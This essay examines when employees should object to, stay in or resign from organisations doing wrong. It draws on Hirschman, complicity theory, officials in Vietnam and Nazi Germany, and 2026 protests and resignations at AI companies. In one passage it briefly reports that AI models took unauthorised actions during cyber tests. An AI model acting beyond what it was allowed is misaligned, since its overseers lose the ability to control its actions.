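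In a 1974 article, Hirschman argued that people who cannot leave still have power through voice, and that those with "nowhere to exit to" use it with particular energy. His examples were the supporters of Barry Goldwater and George McGovern, who were far from the political centre but secured their candidates' presidential nominations in 1964 and 1972. Both candidates then lost by landslides, so their supporters' power did not extend far beyond their parties.

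The article also describes two studies relevant to the dispute. John Orbell and Toru Uno surveyed residents of Columbus, Ohio, in 1966 about neighbourhood problems, and found that black residents were more likely to turn to political action than white residents of similar status in similar areas. Hirschman thought this was because segregated housing made it harder for black residents to move. J. S. MacDonald found that in the decade before the First World War, the Italian provinces with low emigration had more labour militancy and more socialist voters. These findings support the claim that people who can't leave complain more. They don't show that such people get what they want, which Clark and colleagues deny.

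### Public evils

Most of Hirschman's book is about things a person can escape by leaving. A customer who changes her brand of toothpaste no longer has to care how the old one tastes. At the end of his chapter on loyalty, Hirschman turned to organisations whose output affects people whether or not they belong. A parent can take her children out of a bad state school, but she will still live among people educated there. Economists call things that everyone in a community shares public goods, and Hirschman called the harmful ones public evils. Someone who resigns from a government that is heading for a nuclear war would still be exposed to the war.

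A member has a reason not to exit, even if she is deeply unhappy, when her departure would make the organisation worse and she would still care about its conduct after she left. This reason can get stronger as the organisation becomes more dangerous. Hirschman accepted the uncomfortable implication that powerful states may need "a measure of spinelessness" among their more enlightened officials, so that some are still inside and influential when a catastrophe threatens.

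Hirschman did not conclude that such people should never leave. Someone who resigns from an organisation that produces a public evil can go on fighting it, so she is choosing between voice from inside and voice from outside, and has to ask when she would be more effective outside. This resembles an objection that the political theorist Brian Barry made in a 1974 review of the book. Barry thought Hirschman had failed to separate the decision whether to leave from the decision whether to speak. A member may leave noisily or silently, and may also stay and say nothing, as most employees probably do.

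Ana's pump is a public evil only for people who use it, and she may not be diabetic. But her code will keep running after she leaves, so she too has a reason to care about the output.

### The officials who did not resign over Vietnam

Hirschman suspected that reasoning of this kind had kept too many people in the United States government. Several senior officials under President Lyndon Johnson had serious doubts about the Vietnam War, yet none resigned in public protest. Hirschman found this puzzling in a country with a strong tradition of exit, whose settlers had left Europe and whose citizens were used to moving on when dissatisfied.

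Hirschman relied partly on an account by James Thomson, a former East Asia official. Thomson described how the Johnson administration tamed its dissenters by giving them a recognised role. George Ball, the under secretary of state, became the resident devil's advocate on Vietnam. His colleagues invited him to make his case, after which he felt he had done his duty and they felt they had heard the other side. When Bill Moyers, a White House aide, arrived at a meeting, Johnson would greet him as the man who wanted to stop the bombing.

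Hirschman thought this arrangement deprived the dissenters of most of their power. Once everyone knows what Ball is going to say, they can discount it in advance. A dissenter who agrees to be a loyal member of the team has also given up his strongest source of influence, the threat to resign in protest. In the diagram, he objects at a steady level and never reaches the jump.

Staying was also easy to justify. An official could tell himself that the policy would be even worse without him, and that he was saving his influence for a more important moment. Thomson called this the effectiveness trap. It is hard to escape because an official can always expect a more important moment later. Hirschman added that an official who holds on to a prestigious job can see himself as public-spirited, or even as a private martyr. These mixed motives make people stay longer than the public interest requires.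 The theory of public evils therefore explains why an official might be right to stay, and also why his own belief that he is right is poor evidence that he should.

In his 1974 article, Hirschman reported that events since the book had largely confirmed this picture, despite "a few interesting exits". Four aides to Henry Kissinger, then national security adviser, had left over the invasion of Cambodia in 1970, but they did not publicise their reasons. He also mentioned that Thomas Franck and Edward Weisband were collecting data on senior resignations in the United States and Britain. They published their results in 1975. According to The Intercept's summary of the American results, only 34 resignations between 1900 and 1970 involved some public protest, and only one of those officials later returned to a post at least as high. The others' careers may have suffered for reasons besides the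 protest, but this record would probably still deter an ambitious official from resigning in public protest.

George Kenney, who had read Hirschman, resigned as the State Department's deputy chief of Yugoslav affairs in 1992 because the United States was standing by during the war in Bosnia. His resignation letter was front-page news, and three colleagues followed him the next year. But when The Intercept interviewed him in 2017 about officials who objected to the new Trump administration, he advised them to stay and obstruct it from inside. He thought nobody would listen to a middle-ranking official who left, and that anyone senior enough to be heard was unlikely to go. This advice is closer to the formal model than to what he did himself. Quiet obstruction also lacks the main benefit Hirschman saw in voice, because those in charge do not learn from it what is wrong.

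### Recovery and duty

Hirschman described his approach as both positive and normative, but the normative part was mostly advice about designing institutions. He thought many institutions should make voice easier relative to exit. The claim that a particular member is obliged to use voice goes further than this advice.

Hirschman also measures success by recovery from decline, but a wrongful organisation need not be in decline. Ana's firm could have growing sales and contented staff while it hides the test result. If concealment has been its policy since it was founded, it has no better state to return to. An employee may also have duties even when the organisation will not recover. Suppose Ana is certain that her managers will ignore her. Hirschman would count her objection as failed voice, but on Kutz's account of complicity, it could still matter that she stops intending to do her part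 and makes this clear to the others.

Even if only results matter, Ana's calculation as a member differs from the one her patients would want her to make. For her, staying to object was worthwhile only if the chance of reform was at least 37.5%. But if the real chance is only 2% and reform would prevent all ten overdoses, a written objection would prevent 0.2 serious injuries on average, worth $200,000 at $1 million per injury. A patient could reasonably expect her to write one before she left.

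## Objecting from inside

A single written objection would take Ana an hour. Other ways of objecting from inside the firm require much more of her. If she takes the head of engineering aside, she risks an awkward conversation, and he can later deny it happened. He can't deny a signed memo, but a patient's lawyer may read it one day, and Ana can no longer claim that she didn't understand the test result.

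Refusing a task means disobeying. If Ana declines to approve the release, her manager could discipline her or give the job to someone else. But the colleague who takes over will probably ask why she refused, and then has to decide whether to approve the release knowing her reasons. The effect of refusing depends a good deal on the task. If the firm can't ship the pump without the signature of the engineer who wrote the dosing code, Ana can delay the release, whereas refusing to proofread the manual would achieve very little.

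A petition spreads the risk over many people, but somebody has to organise it and the signers have to agree on the wording. Suppose 40 of the 200 employees would each sign a letter about the pump, but only if they were sure that 29 others would too. Unless they can find out who else would sign, all 40 stay silent. In early 2026, staff of Google and OpenAI published a letter on military AI partly to solve this problem. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, they accused officials of trying to make each company fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand".

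Public protest by current employees tends to be the riskiest way to object from inside. In April 2024, Google workers held sit-ins in New York and Sunnyvale against Project Nimbus, a cloud contract with the Israeli government. The newsletter HR NEWS reports that Google fired about 28 people that week, and that campaigners put the eventual total at about 50. Google said the fired workers had disrupted work and made colleagues feel unsafe, but some of them said that many of those fired had never entered the offices. American law protects employees who act together for "mutual aid or protection", but it is uncertain whether this covers a protest about how a customer uses the product.

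### When silence makes someone complicit

Donohue's argument that silence can amount to complicity is roughly:

1. We have some duties concerning how other people decide what to do. For example, we shouldn't lie to them or manipulate them.
2. One of these is a duty of care. We should take reasonable care that others don't form or keep false beliefs because of what we say, do or leave unsaid.
3. Sometimes we can meet this duty only by speaking up.
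4. If someone fails in such a duty concerning a wrong, and another person goes on to commit it, the one who failed is complicit in that wrong.
5. So a silent person can be complicit, even if her silence caused nothing and she intended nothing by it.

Donohue illustrates premise 3 with Benedict, who sits on the board of a corporation, knows that it is doing something seriously wrong, and says nothing to his fellow directors, the regulators or the press. His position obliges him to speak. People generally owe each other such duties, so membership doesn't create them, but a job can make them much more definite.

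Premise 4 is easier to doubt. A critic could blame Benedict for keeping quiet but deny that he shares responsibility for what the corporation did. Donohue raises this difficulty herself in *A Deliberative Conception of Moral Complicity* (2021). It matters in practice because she thinks a complicit person may owe the victims an apology or reparation. If the accountant at Ana's firm is at fault only for his silence, it is unclear whether he owes the patients anything. Donohue's main support for the premise is that we call people like Benedict complicit, and that theories about causes or intentions can't explain why. That is some evidence, but people use the word "complicit" loosely and may mean only that he should have spoken up.

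Ana's managers already know the test result, but many of her colleagues don't. If she sits silently through the release meeting, those colleagues will reasonably assume that the person who wrote the code sees no problem with it, so she fails in her duty of care. Ana was already complicit on the other accounts, so in her case Donohue adds only a specific duty to speak.

Dev, a trainee in his first month, is a harder case, because nobody would listen to him. Donohue thinks someone in his position can still have a duty to speak. She argues that we are often less certain than we suppose that others will ignore us, and that it is often wrong to treat colleagues as objects whose behaviour we predict when they can respond to reasons. She also points out that other duties don't lapse when fulfilling them does no good, such as the duty to keep a promise that no longer benefits anybody. She admits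 that this isn't much of an argument. The point about uncertainty seems the best of these, but it gets weaker each time the managers ignore someone more senior than Dev.

Dev's duty is in any case lighter than Ana's. Donohue follows the philosopher Jennifer Lackey, who treats the duty to object as an imperfect one, like the duty to give to charity. Nobody has to object on every occasion, and how much the duty requires depends on the speaker's status and what others are doing. If Ana objects at the meeting, Dev might do enough by saying he agrees with her.

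### Objecting and carrying on

Suppose Ana objects once and then goes back to preparing the release. Donohue argues that our conduct expresses a view about what is permissible, whatever we privately believe. In her example, Betsy drives Adam to a bank knowing that he is going to rob it.

The fact that driving Adam would help him is a reason for Betsy to do it only if what he is going to do is permissible, such as meeting his daughter at the airport. So by driving him to a robbery, Betsy acts as though robbery were permissible. She is complicit because she fails to take care that her conduct doesn't support a false belief. The argument doesn't apply if Adam has deceived her about his plans.

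Donohue then imagines that Betsy spends the whole drive explaining why robbery is wrong. She still thinks Betsy is complicit but notes that others disagree. She takes the disagreement as support for her theory, since it is equally unclear whether Betsy has failed in her duty to Adam in this case.

The example instead seems to be evidence against the theory. Adam has just heard at length that Betsy thinks robbery is wrong, so he can hardly mistake her opinion. If she is still complicit, the obvious reason is that she drove the car. Donohue suggests that we might treat such cooperation as a moral category separate from complicity, but the distinction would probably not matter to the people in the bank.

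So Ana's continued work doesn't cancel her objection, which her managers have heard and can still act on, but objecting doesn't end her complicity. The objection's force now depends on what work she does. If she tells everyone that she is staying to fix the dosing fault and works only on that, her conduct supports her objection. If she returns to preparing the release, her managers may conclude that they can live with her objection, as President Johnson's colleagues did with their official dissenters. She could avoid this inconsistency without resigning by refusing to prepare the release.

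The accountant, who does no work on the pump, may need to do less. Donohue doubts that someone who has argued a matter out with a friend has a duty to object again the next time it comes up. Similarly, one clear objection from the accountant might be enough.

### Protest that nobody expects to work

Suppose the managers have rejected Ana's memo twice and she is sure they would reject it again. The philosopher Thomas Hill defended protest in such cases in a 1979 article, *Symbolic Protest and Calculated Silence*. His central idea is that someone who belongs to a group doing serious wrong has a reason to dissociate herself from it, by making clear that she does not stand with it, even if her protest won't stop the wrong.

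This would explain why Ana has a reason to protest that a stranger lacks, since nobody would think a stranger stood with the firm. It also shows that a protest can do only so much for her, because she can't plausibly dissociate herself from the pump in a memo while she still maintains its software.

A natural objection is that such a protest mainly serves the protester's self-image. The patients get nothing from it, and Ana gets to feel blameless. Philosophers sometimes call this moral self-indulgence, and some protesters are surely guilty of it. One test is whether Ana would give up the protest for something more useful. Suppose a quiet word with a sympathetic director has a 5% chance of getting the pump fixed before release, and a public denunciation would eliminate that chance. With ten overdoses at stake, the quiet word would prevent half an overdose on average. If Ana denounces the firm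 anyway, she cares too much about how she looks.

The objection has much less force when she has no more useful option, because the patients then lose nothing by her protest. Silence can be just as self-flattering as protest, and may have been for the officials who kept quiet about Vietnam.

Still, dissociation seems a weaker reason than prevention. If Ana might lose her job for protesting, most people would forgive her for not writing a third memo that everyone will ignore, but fewer would forgive her for not writing the first.

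### Google and the Pentagon

The best-known successful staff protest at an AI company was against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the company's part in it. That June, Google told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019, and it published AI principles that ruled out weapons. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) credits the protest with forcing Google out of the project. This is plausible, although some employees had also resigned and outside academics had joined the criticism. The Pentagon continued the programme with other contractors, including Palantir, so the protesters changed Google's conduct much more than the military's.

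Google dropped the pledge on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. By April 2026 it was negotiating to supply its Gemini models for classified military work. According to Financial Express, more than 600 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse. They argued that "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses. They also warned that on classified systems, harmful uses could occur without their knowledge. This is a particular problem for employees who stay and object, because they can't object to uses that secrecy rules hide from them.

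The letter is dated 27 April, and HR NEWS reports that Google announced the contract that month. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that on 1 May the Department of War (the Pentagon) listed Google among eight companies with such agreements. Private lobbying did no better than the petition. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner describes fighting the deal from inside while senior managers insisted that Google wouldn't give way.

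The outcomes may have differed partly because a company that refused now had more to lose. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk. Google was also competing with Amazon and Microsoft for government work. In terms of the formal model of exit and voice, Google's managers probably valued what they would have lost by refusing more than the continued support of the people complaining.

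Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, stopped working the day after Google announced the contract, using sick leave and holiday. She resigned in October (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). She had concluded that petitions were not enough and that the staff should have gone on strike. Managers would have found a strike harder to ignore, but it is unclear how many people would have joined one. She says many of her colleagues accept that the West needs military AI to defend itself against Russia and China.

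### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

In July 2026, employees of several rival companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a joint statement about automated AI research, in which AI systems build better ones. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of this research, though they did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They thought society might need more time, but that competition prevented any company or country from slowing down alone.

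Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, gave the number of signers on the day after publication, and it later passed 1,300. These were small minorities of the companies' staff. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reproduced an early count by Andrew Trask, who took staff numbers from LinkedIn:

| Company | Signers | Share of staff |
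|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, wrote in their open letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the OpenAI figure eventually reached 394. In *Pacing the Frontier*, akrolsmir (2026) counted 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous, in a copy of the list from the first day. Nearly a quarter seems a lot for a statement that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed, though some signers may simply dislike publicity.

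It is doubtful whether the petition put pressure on the employers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped to shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A petition that managers helped to write is a poor test of whether staff can change managers' minds. It may have been more useful for showing people where others stood. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate.

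Getting so many signatures required mild wording. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI, accused the signers of understating the danger. He said experts disagree over whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, the authorities would close it at once. thezvi thought the vagueness was deliberate and correct, because it let people with different views of the danger sign the same request.

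Donohue's duty of care suggests that this has a drawback, because an employee who thinks catastrophe is likely and signs a mild statement without comment may give readers a false idea of what she believes. The organisers reduced this risk by letting signers attach personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI used his comment to describe a "deadly race" that the world must coordinate to slow down in order to survive.

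By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both taken steps to pause training, which Fortune (2026) attributed partly to growing concern among staff and others. But the companies were also investigating incidents in which their models had taken unauthorised actions during cyber tests. Those incidents could explain the pauses even without the letter. A day after the letter appeared, thezvi noted that Altman had already spoken of partly halting work at OpenAI to deal with such problems.

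Later steps came closer to what the signers had asked for. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in November OpenAI published a measure of how its base models had improved and proposed using it to pace development. According to thezvi's *AI #197*, by early December OpenAI had also agreed to admit some outside evaluators, and Amodei had set out what he thought AI legislation should contain. Both companies had supported the letter from the start, so they might have done all this without it.

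The signers had addressed their request to the US government, but Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, describes President Donald Trump as strongly opposed to pacing AI development and to any binding regulation of AI. Wiblin thinks the newly elected Congress is more likely to pass narrower measures, such as legal protection for whistleblowers at AI companies.

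### How good is the record of staff pressure?

In another essay, Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, calls the record of pressure on AI companies "pretty remarkable" given how little effort people have put into it. He thinks pressure works because many people in the companies want to do the right thing, and because the companies are afraid they will struggle to keep and recruit talent if their staff come to see them as the bad guys. His claim covers pressure from journalists, outside experts and campaigners as well as staff, so it could be true even if staff achieved little by themselves.

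One of his cases concerns a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been promoting privately. It would have stopped American states from imposing many safety rules on AI companies. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite that part. Wiblin thinks the promised changes still wouldn't let states halt dangerous training, which he considers the most important power, and he urges Anthropic's staff to keep objecting. Public criticism seems to have partly succeeded, but it is hard to tell how much the staff contributed.

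The evidence about staff pressure alone is mixed. Google's employees won in 2018 and kept most of their gains for several years. In 2023, OpenAI's employees got Altman reinstated within days of the board dismissing him by threatening to leave. This showed their power, but they used it to restore a chief executive, not to make the company safer. The 2024 sit-ins and the 2026 letter about classified work did not stop the contracts they opposed. We are also more likely to hear about successes, because newspapers rarely report a petition that a manager quietly talked people out of. "Remarkable" is too strong a word for staff pressure, but it does seem to work sometimes, particularly when many people join in and agreeing would do the company little harm.

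A modest record of success may still justify the easier and safer forms of objection. Signing a letter takes a few minutes, so even a 1% chance of changing a dangerous decision makes it worthwhile if the employer is unlikely to retaliate. Someone who joins a sit-in may lose her job, and could reasonably want much better odds.

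## Resigning, or staying to limit the harm

Suppose Ana's managers have read her memo and are going ahead with the release. Many people would say that she now has to leave. The strongest argument for this is:

1. The firm is doing its patients a serious wrong.
2. While Ana works there, she contributes to that wrong.
3. A person must stop contributing to a serious wrong.
4. Ana can stop contributing only by resigning.
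5. So Ana must resign.

The argument for resigning doesn't depend on whether it saves anyone. A courier who discovers that his parcels contain poison ought to stop delivering them, even if the sender can easily find another courier.

Premise 4 is often false, because an employee may be able to change jobs inside the organisation. Ana could move to a team that makes thermometers, but only if the firm has harmless work to offer. Robert O'Callahan, who left Google in September 2026, worked on chip-design tools and thought his team's goal of making AI much cheaper was bad for people. According to the Financial Express article *'Want future work to be pro-human'*, he found it "practically impossible" to move to a Google project that wouldn't speed up AI.

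Premise 3 needs an exception for cases like Lepora and Goodin's aid agencies, since the refugees might have starved if the agencies had left. The premise should allow someone to keep contributing if that is the only way to prevent something considerably worse.

Employees who stay usually justify it in one of two ways. Some say a replacement would do the same work, so leaving would achieve nothing. Others say they can reduce the harm by staying, so leaving would make it worse.

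### Promises an employee can no longer keep

J. Patrick Dobel, who writes about ethics in public office, argued in 1999 that discussions of resignation focus too much on dramatic disagreements over principle. Someone who takes an office promises to carry out its obligations. Dobel thought this promise presupposes that she has the integrity to make and keep promises, is competent to do the work, and can be effective. If any of these conditions fails, she has a strong moral reason to resign, even if she agrees with the policy.

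All three could fail in Ana's case. Her managers might require her to tell hospitals that the pump passed its tests, and she could then no longer do her job honestly. She might lack the skills to fix the fault while holding a post that someone with those skills could fill. Or her managers might stop inviting her to the meetings where they make decisions about the pump.

Dobel was writing about officials, who owe their duties to the public, but Ana's contract is with the firm, which may consider her effective as long as she writes code and keeps quiet. Dobel's account gives her a reason to leave only if her job also includes a promise to the patients, as many engineers think theirs does.

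Staying to limit the harm must be effective to be justified, so someone who stays has a reason to leave once she loses her influence. Dobel also thought that the option of resigning gives people leverage, which Johnson's dissenters lost, and helps them set limits.

### "They would just hire someone else"

Ana's firm can replace her in a month. That does not excuse what she has already done, as Gardner's arms dealer example shows, but it is a reason to doubt that resigning would help any patients.

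Ana's resignation would probably help a little. The firm would lose a month's work, and her replacement might spot the fault. Hiring him would leave another employer with a vacancy, and somewhere along the chain an employer may give up and leave a post empty. In a simple market where employers and workers respond equally strongly to changes in pay, each person who permanently leaves a profession reduces the number working in it by half a job. For ordinary programmers, this loss is spread over thousands of firms, so it would hardly affect Ana's firm. It matters more if only a few hundred people can do the work. O'Callahan accepted that his own departure would have a very small impact, because millions of people contribute to AI, but he denied that it would have "no impact".

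Replaceability is also a poor reason to stay. If the patients will be equally badly off whether or not Ana works on the pump, they gain nothing from her staying, and she could do something more useful, such as testing devices for the regulator. At most, her being replaceable shows that the effect on patients doesn't settle whether she should stay. She would still have Kutz's reason to leave, that she should stop intending to do her part.

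People who stay often say both that anyone could do their job and that things would be worse without them. These claims could both be true if, for example, anyone could write Ana's code but hardly anyone else would press for a delay. But the second claim needs its own evidence, including some idea of who would replace them.

### What staying would have to achieve

If nobody intervenes, the pump will injure about 10 people. Suppose staying gives Ana a 10% chance of stopping the release. Then staying averts 1 injury on average, which seems a good reason to stay.

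But she also has to keep doing her job. Suppose she is better at it than her replacement would be, so the firm launches earlier and sells 5,000 more pumps. At 1 overdose per 10,000 pumps, those will injure another 0.5 people on average, unless she stops the release. If *p* is her chance of stopping it and *h* is the extra harm her work does, staying averts 10*p* − (1 − *p*)*h* injuries. For various values, this comes to:

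| Chance of stopping the release | No extra harm | 0.5 extra injuries | 1 extra injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.03 | −0.45 |
| 2% | 0.20 | −0.29 | −0.78 |

A negative number means that patients would be better off if she left. Even the positive numbers overstate the benefit of staying, because they leave out any good she might do by leaving. A public resignation with a 4% chance of stopping the release would avert 0.4 injuries on average, which in six of the nine cases is better than staying.

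Ana can't reliably estimate her chance of success, and she has an incentive to think it is high, because then she can keep her salary with a clear conscience. Suppose she puts it at 10% when it is really 3%, and her work causes extra harm equivalent to 0.5 injuries. She believes that, on balance, she is preventing about half an injury, but she is causing about a fifth of one. Her daily experience wouldn't reveal the mistake, since the release will probably go ahead whether her chance is 10% or 3%.

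She could protect herself by writing down what she expects to change and by when, and showing it to a friend outside the firm. If she expected a delay by March and there is none, she should be wary of changing the date to June.

### Lösener and Moltke

The political theorist Hannah Arendt, who fled Nazi Germany, rejected the excuse of officials who said they had stayed to prevent worse. She thought that obedience in politics is support, and that the regime would have collapsed if everyone who claimed to oppose it had quit. She warned that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". In *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, Luban (2021) tests her view on two lawyers who kept their posts in the Third Reich.

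Bernhard Lösener, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1930, was the Interior Ministry's legal specialist on Jews. In September 1935, his superior sent him to Nuremberg to help draft the race laws that Hitler wanted to announce at the party rally. By Lösener's account, the drafters produced four versions, and Hitler chose the mildest. Lösener then spent years trying to keep the legal definition of a Jew narrow. A 1933 law had covered anyone with one Jewish grandparent, and some radicals wanted to include people with one Jewish great-grandparent. The decree he helped write generally required three Jewish grandparents.

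He claimed that this protected as many as 100,000 people of partly Jewish descent. He also claimed to have saved 20,000 Jews with non-Jewish spouses by persuading Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, not to deport them. But he drafted a letter proposing to sterilise everyone whom the Nazis classed as half-Jewish. He later said he proposed this to save them from death, and had first made sure the plan was technically impossible. In December 1941, he learned of the mass murder of deported German Jews near Riga and asked for a transfer. He waited fifteen months to start his new job, and handled the most urgent work of his old one in the meantime.

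Luban thinks Lösener's numbers are too high. Lösener was counting people on paper, and the right classification did not guarantee anyone's safety. Only about 20,000 Jews survived in Germany, many of them in hiding. Himmler may have had his own reasons for the exemption, and if the war had gone on, the regime would almost certainly have turned on the people Lösener had protected. Lösener was sure a party zealot would have replaced him, but his superior, Wilhelm Stuckart, was partly on his side and might have chosen someone like him. Lösener also spent ten years in the post, and he doesn't explain in his memoir what he did when he wasn't arguing about definitions.

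Helmuth James von Moltke, an international lawyer who was never a Nazi, became a civilian adviser to the Abwehr, Germany's military intelligence service, in 1939. He tried to make the armed forces comply with international law. That November, he opposed a measure on economic warfare that the other 25 people at the meeting supported. He lost, but his chief backed him the next morning, and he won within days. In 1940 he insisted on recording his dissent on another question, probably the shooting of French prisoners, and Hitler then issued an order that adopted Moltke's conclusion. In September 1941 he stopped a plan to send 500 Jewish hostages to their deaths for every German soldier killed.

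Moltke often failed to stop the measures he opposed. In November 1941 he delayed a decree from Lösener's ministry that made German Jews living abroad stateless, but the government issued it later that month. He could not prevent Hitler's 1942 order to shoot captured commandos. In 1943 he delayed the conscription of Dutch, French and Belgian civilians for forced labour, and told his wife that he had saved ten days of normal life for hundreds of thousands of people. Outside his job, he organised a secret group that planned for Germany after Hitler. The regime executed him in January 1945.

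Luban concludes that Moltke made no causal contribution to the army's crimes, because he put all his professional effort into preventing them. This may be slightly generous, since the Abwehr also served the war effort, and Moltke argued that obeying international law was good for the conduct of the war. Lösener did good by narrowing the laws and harm by helping to write them, and Luban thinks neither contribution cancels the other.

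Despite these doubts, Luban thinks Arendt was wrong. Both men saved lives by staying, and neither would have started a wave of resignations by leaving. If every official had resigned, the regime might well have fallen, but an official deciding whether to resign knows that very few others will.

Luban acknowledges that the two men are not representative. Their cases show that an official could limit harm even under Hitler, but not how often those who tried succeeded. Someone who stayed with good intentions, prevented nothing and gradually stopped trying would probably have left historians little to write about.

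### Telling mitigation from self-deception

Luban's main condition is that people who stay must actually resist, by continually trying to do some good or at least to prevent some concrete evil. The officials who saved their influence over Vietnam for a more important moment don't meet this condition. It is also the easiest condition for other people to check. Moltke could name the measure, the meeting and the number of people against him. If Ana says that she is "keeping safety on the agenda" but can't name anything she has tried to change since the spring, she is probably deceiving herself.

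Ana also needs room to act. Luban calls this *Spielraum*, a German word for the play between the parts of a machine, by which he means how far an official can push back before losing his job or his life. It requires allies, or at least silent sympathisers. Moltke had a sympathetic chief, and he gained more room by winning arguments. If Ana has no allies and can't find any, she is taking part in a harm she can't reduce, and Luban agrees with Arendt that such a person should leave.

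Staying may also get Ana used to the wrong. In a firm where everyone treats ten overdoses as acceptable, she may eventually do so too. Luban suspects that speaking out protects people against this, because they have to rehearse their reasons and would be embarrassed to back down later.

He finds that neither lawyer's judgement decayed. But Lösener, though he opposed persecution, accepted second-class status for Jews, so he could work on race laws for years without going against his principles. People who check only whether they have kept to their original standards may overlook that those standards were low.

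Finally, Ana's presence may reassure new engineers about the pump, much as her silence at the release meeting would. Lepora and Goodin call this complicity by consorting, if it contributes to the wrong. Moltke's opposition was mostly invisible to outsiders, and Friedrich Reck-Malleczewen, a bitter anti-Nazi diarist, accused him of providing cover for the regime. Luban thinks the accusation was unjust and that the good Moltke did far outweighed any cover he provided. Ana could reduce the false reassurance by telling her new colleagues what she thinks of the pump.

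### Leaving quietly or in public

A silent resignation ends Ana's contribution, which is all that premise 3 requires. She avoids a quarrel and keeps her references. But the firm can give a false reason for her departure, such as wanting more time with her family, and engineers who share her doubts never find out that she had them.

A public resignation is more informative than a quiet one. Fewer people will give up a salary over patient safety than will say they are worried about it, so readers have some reason to believe Ana if she resigns. Her resignation may also encourage others to leave or object. But other firms may not want to hire her, and her managers may start to suspect the colleagues she worked with. She could announce that she is leaving over patient safety without releasing the test result, though people would then have to take her word for it.

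Publicity can also mainly benefit the person leaving. Lösener asked the ministry to publicise his transfer as widely as possible because he feared people would connect his name with the murders. This might have helped his reputation, but it would not have helped the Jews he left behind.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project quietly. He was a Pole working in Liverpool when he began research on an atomic bomb, because he feared that Hitler would get one first and hoped that an Allied bomb would deter Hitler from using his. He moved to Los Alamos in early 1944. By his own account, published in 1985, he was shocked to hear General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union. Late in 1944, Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their bomb. His reason for taking part no longer applied, so he asked to leave, and did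 so at the end of December.

Hardly anybody knew why Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project. Security officers suspected him of being a Soviet spy, and he agreed to tell his colleagues only that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. His departure had no visible effect on the project, which tested a bomb seven months later.

Joseph Rotblat's later work had much more influence than his departure from the Manhattan Project. He moved into medical physics and studied the effects of radiation, including fallout from bomb tests. In 1955 he signed the manifesto in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned of nuclear war. Two years later he helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control in private. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. Admirers credit the meetings with helping prepare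 the 1963 treaty that banned most nuclear tests, though the governments had their own reasons for signing it.

Rotblat might have done all this even if he had stayed until 1945, since other Manhattan Project scientists also became campaigners. Leaving probably gave him more moral authority, but only once people knew about it. His case also shows the value of having a definite reason for taking part. Many of his colleagues had joined out of the same fear of a German bomb but carried on when the fear proved groundless.

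### AI researchers who left in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that safety researchers had publicly quit leading AI companies. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, left that month. He wrote to his colleagues that "the world is in peril" from several connected crises, and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is to let values govern actions. He did not name a decision that he objected to. Anthropic thanked him for his work and said that he had not been its head of safety.

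Zoë Hitzig, an economist, left OpenAI when it began testing adverts in ChatGPT. She wrote in *The New York Times* that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs, and that a company that relied on advertising would be tempted to exploit what they had said. OpenAI had said it would label the adverts and that they would not affect the chatbot's answers. Hitzig expected the first adverts to follow those rules but doubted that later ones would.

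Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September after three years of researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not really absorbed what was at stake. Anthropic's staff had, he said, but they were racing to build superhuman AI first because they trusted nobody else to do it carefully. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), neither company immediately responded, though Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension".

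David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, explained in *The Atlantic* in October why he resigned. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he objected that OpenAI looks for problems by trial and error, which guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures get bigger as the systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to operate more like nuclear power plants. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and that it was strengthening security and monitoring.

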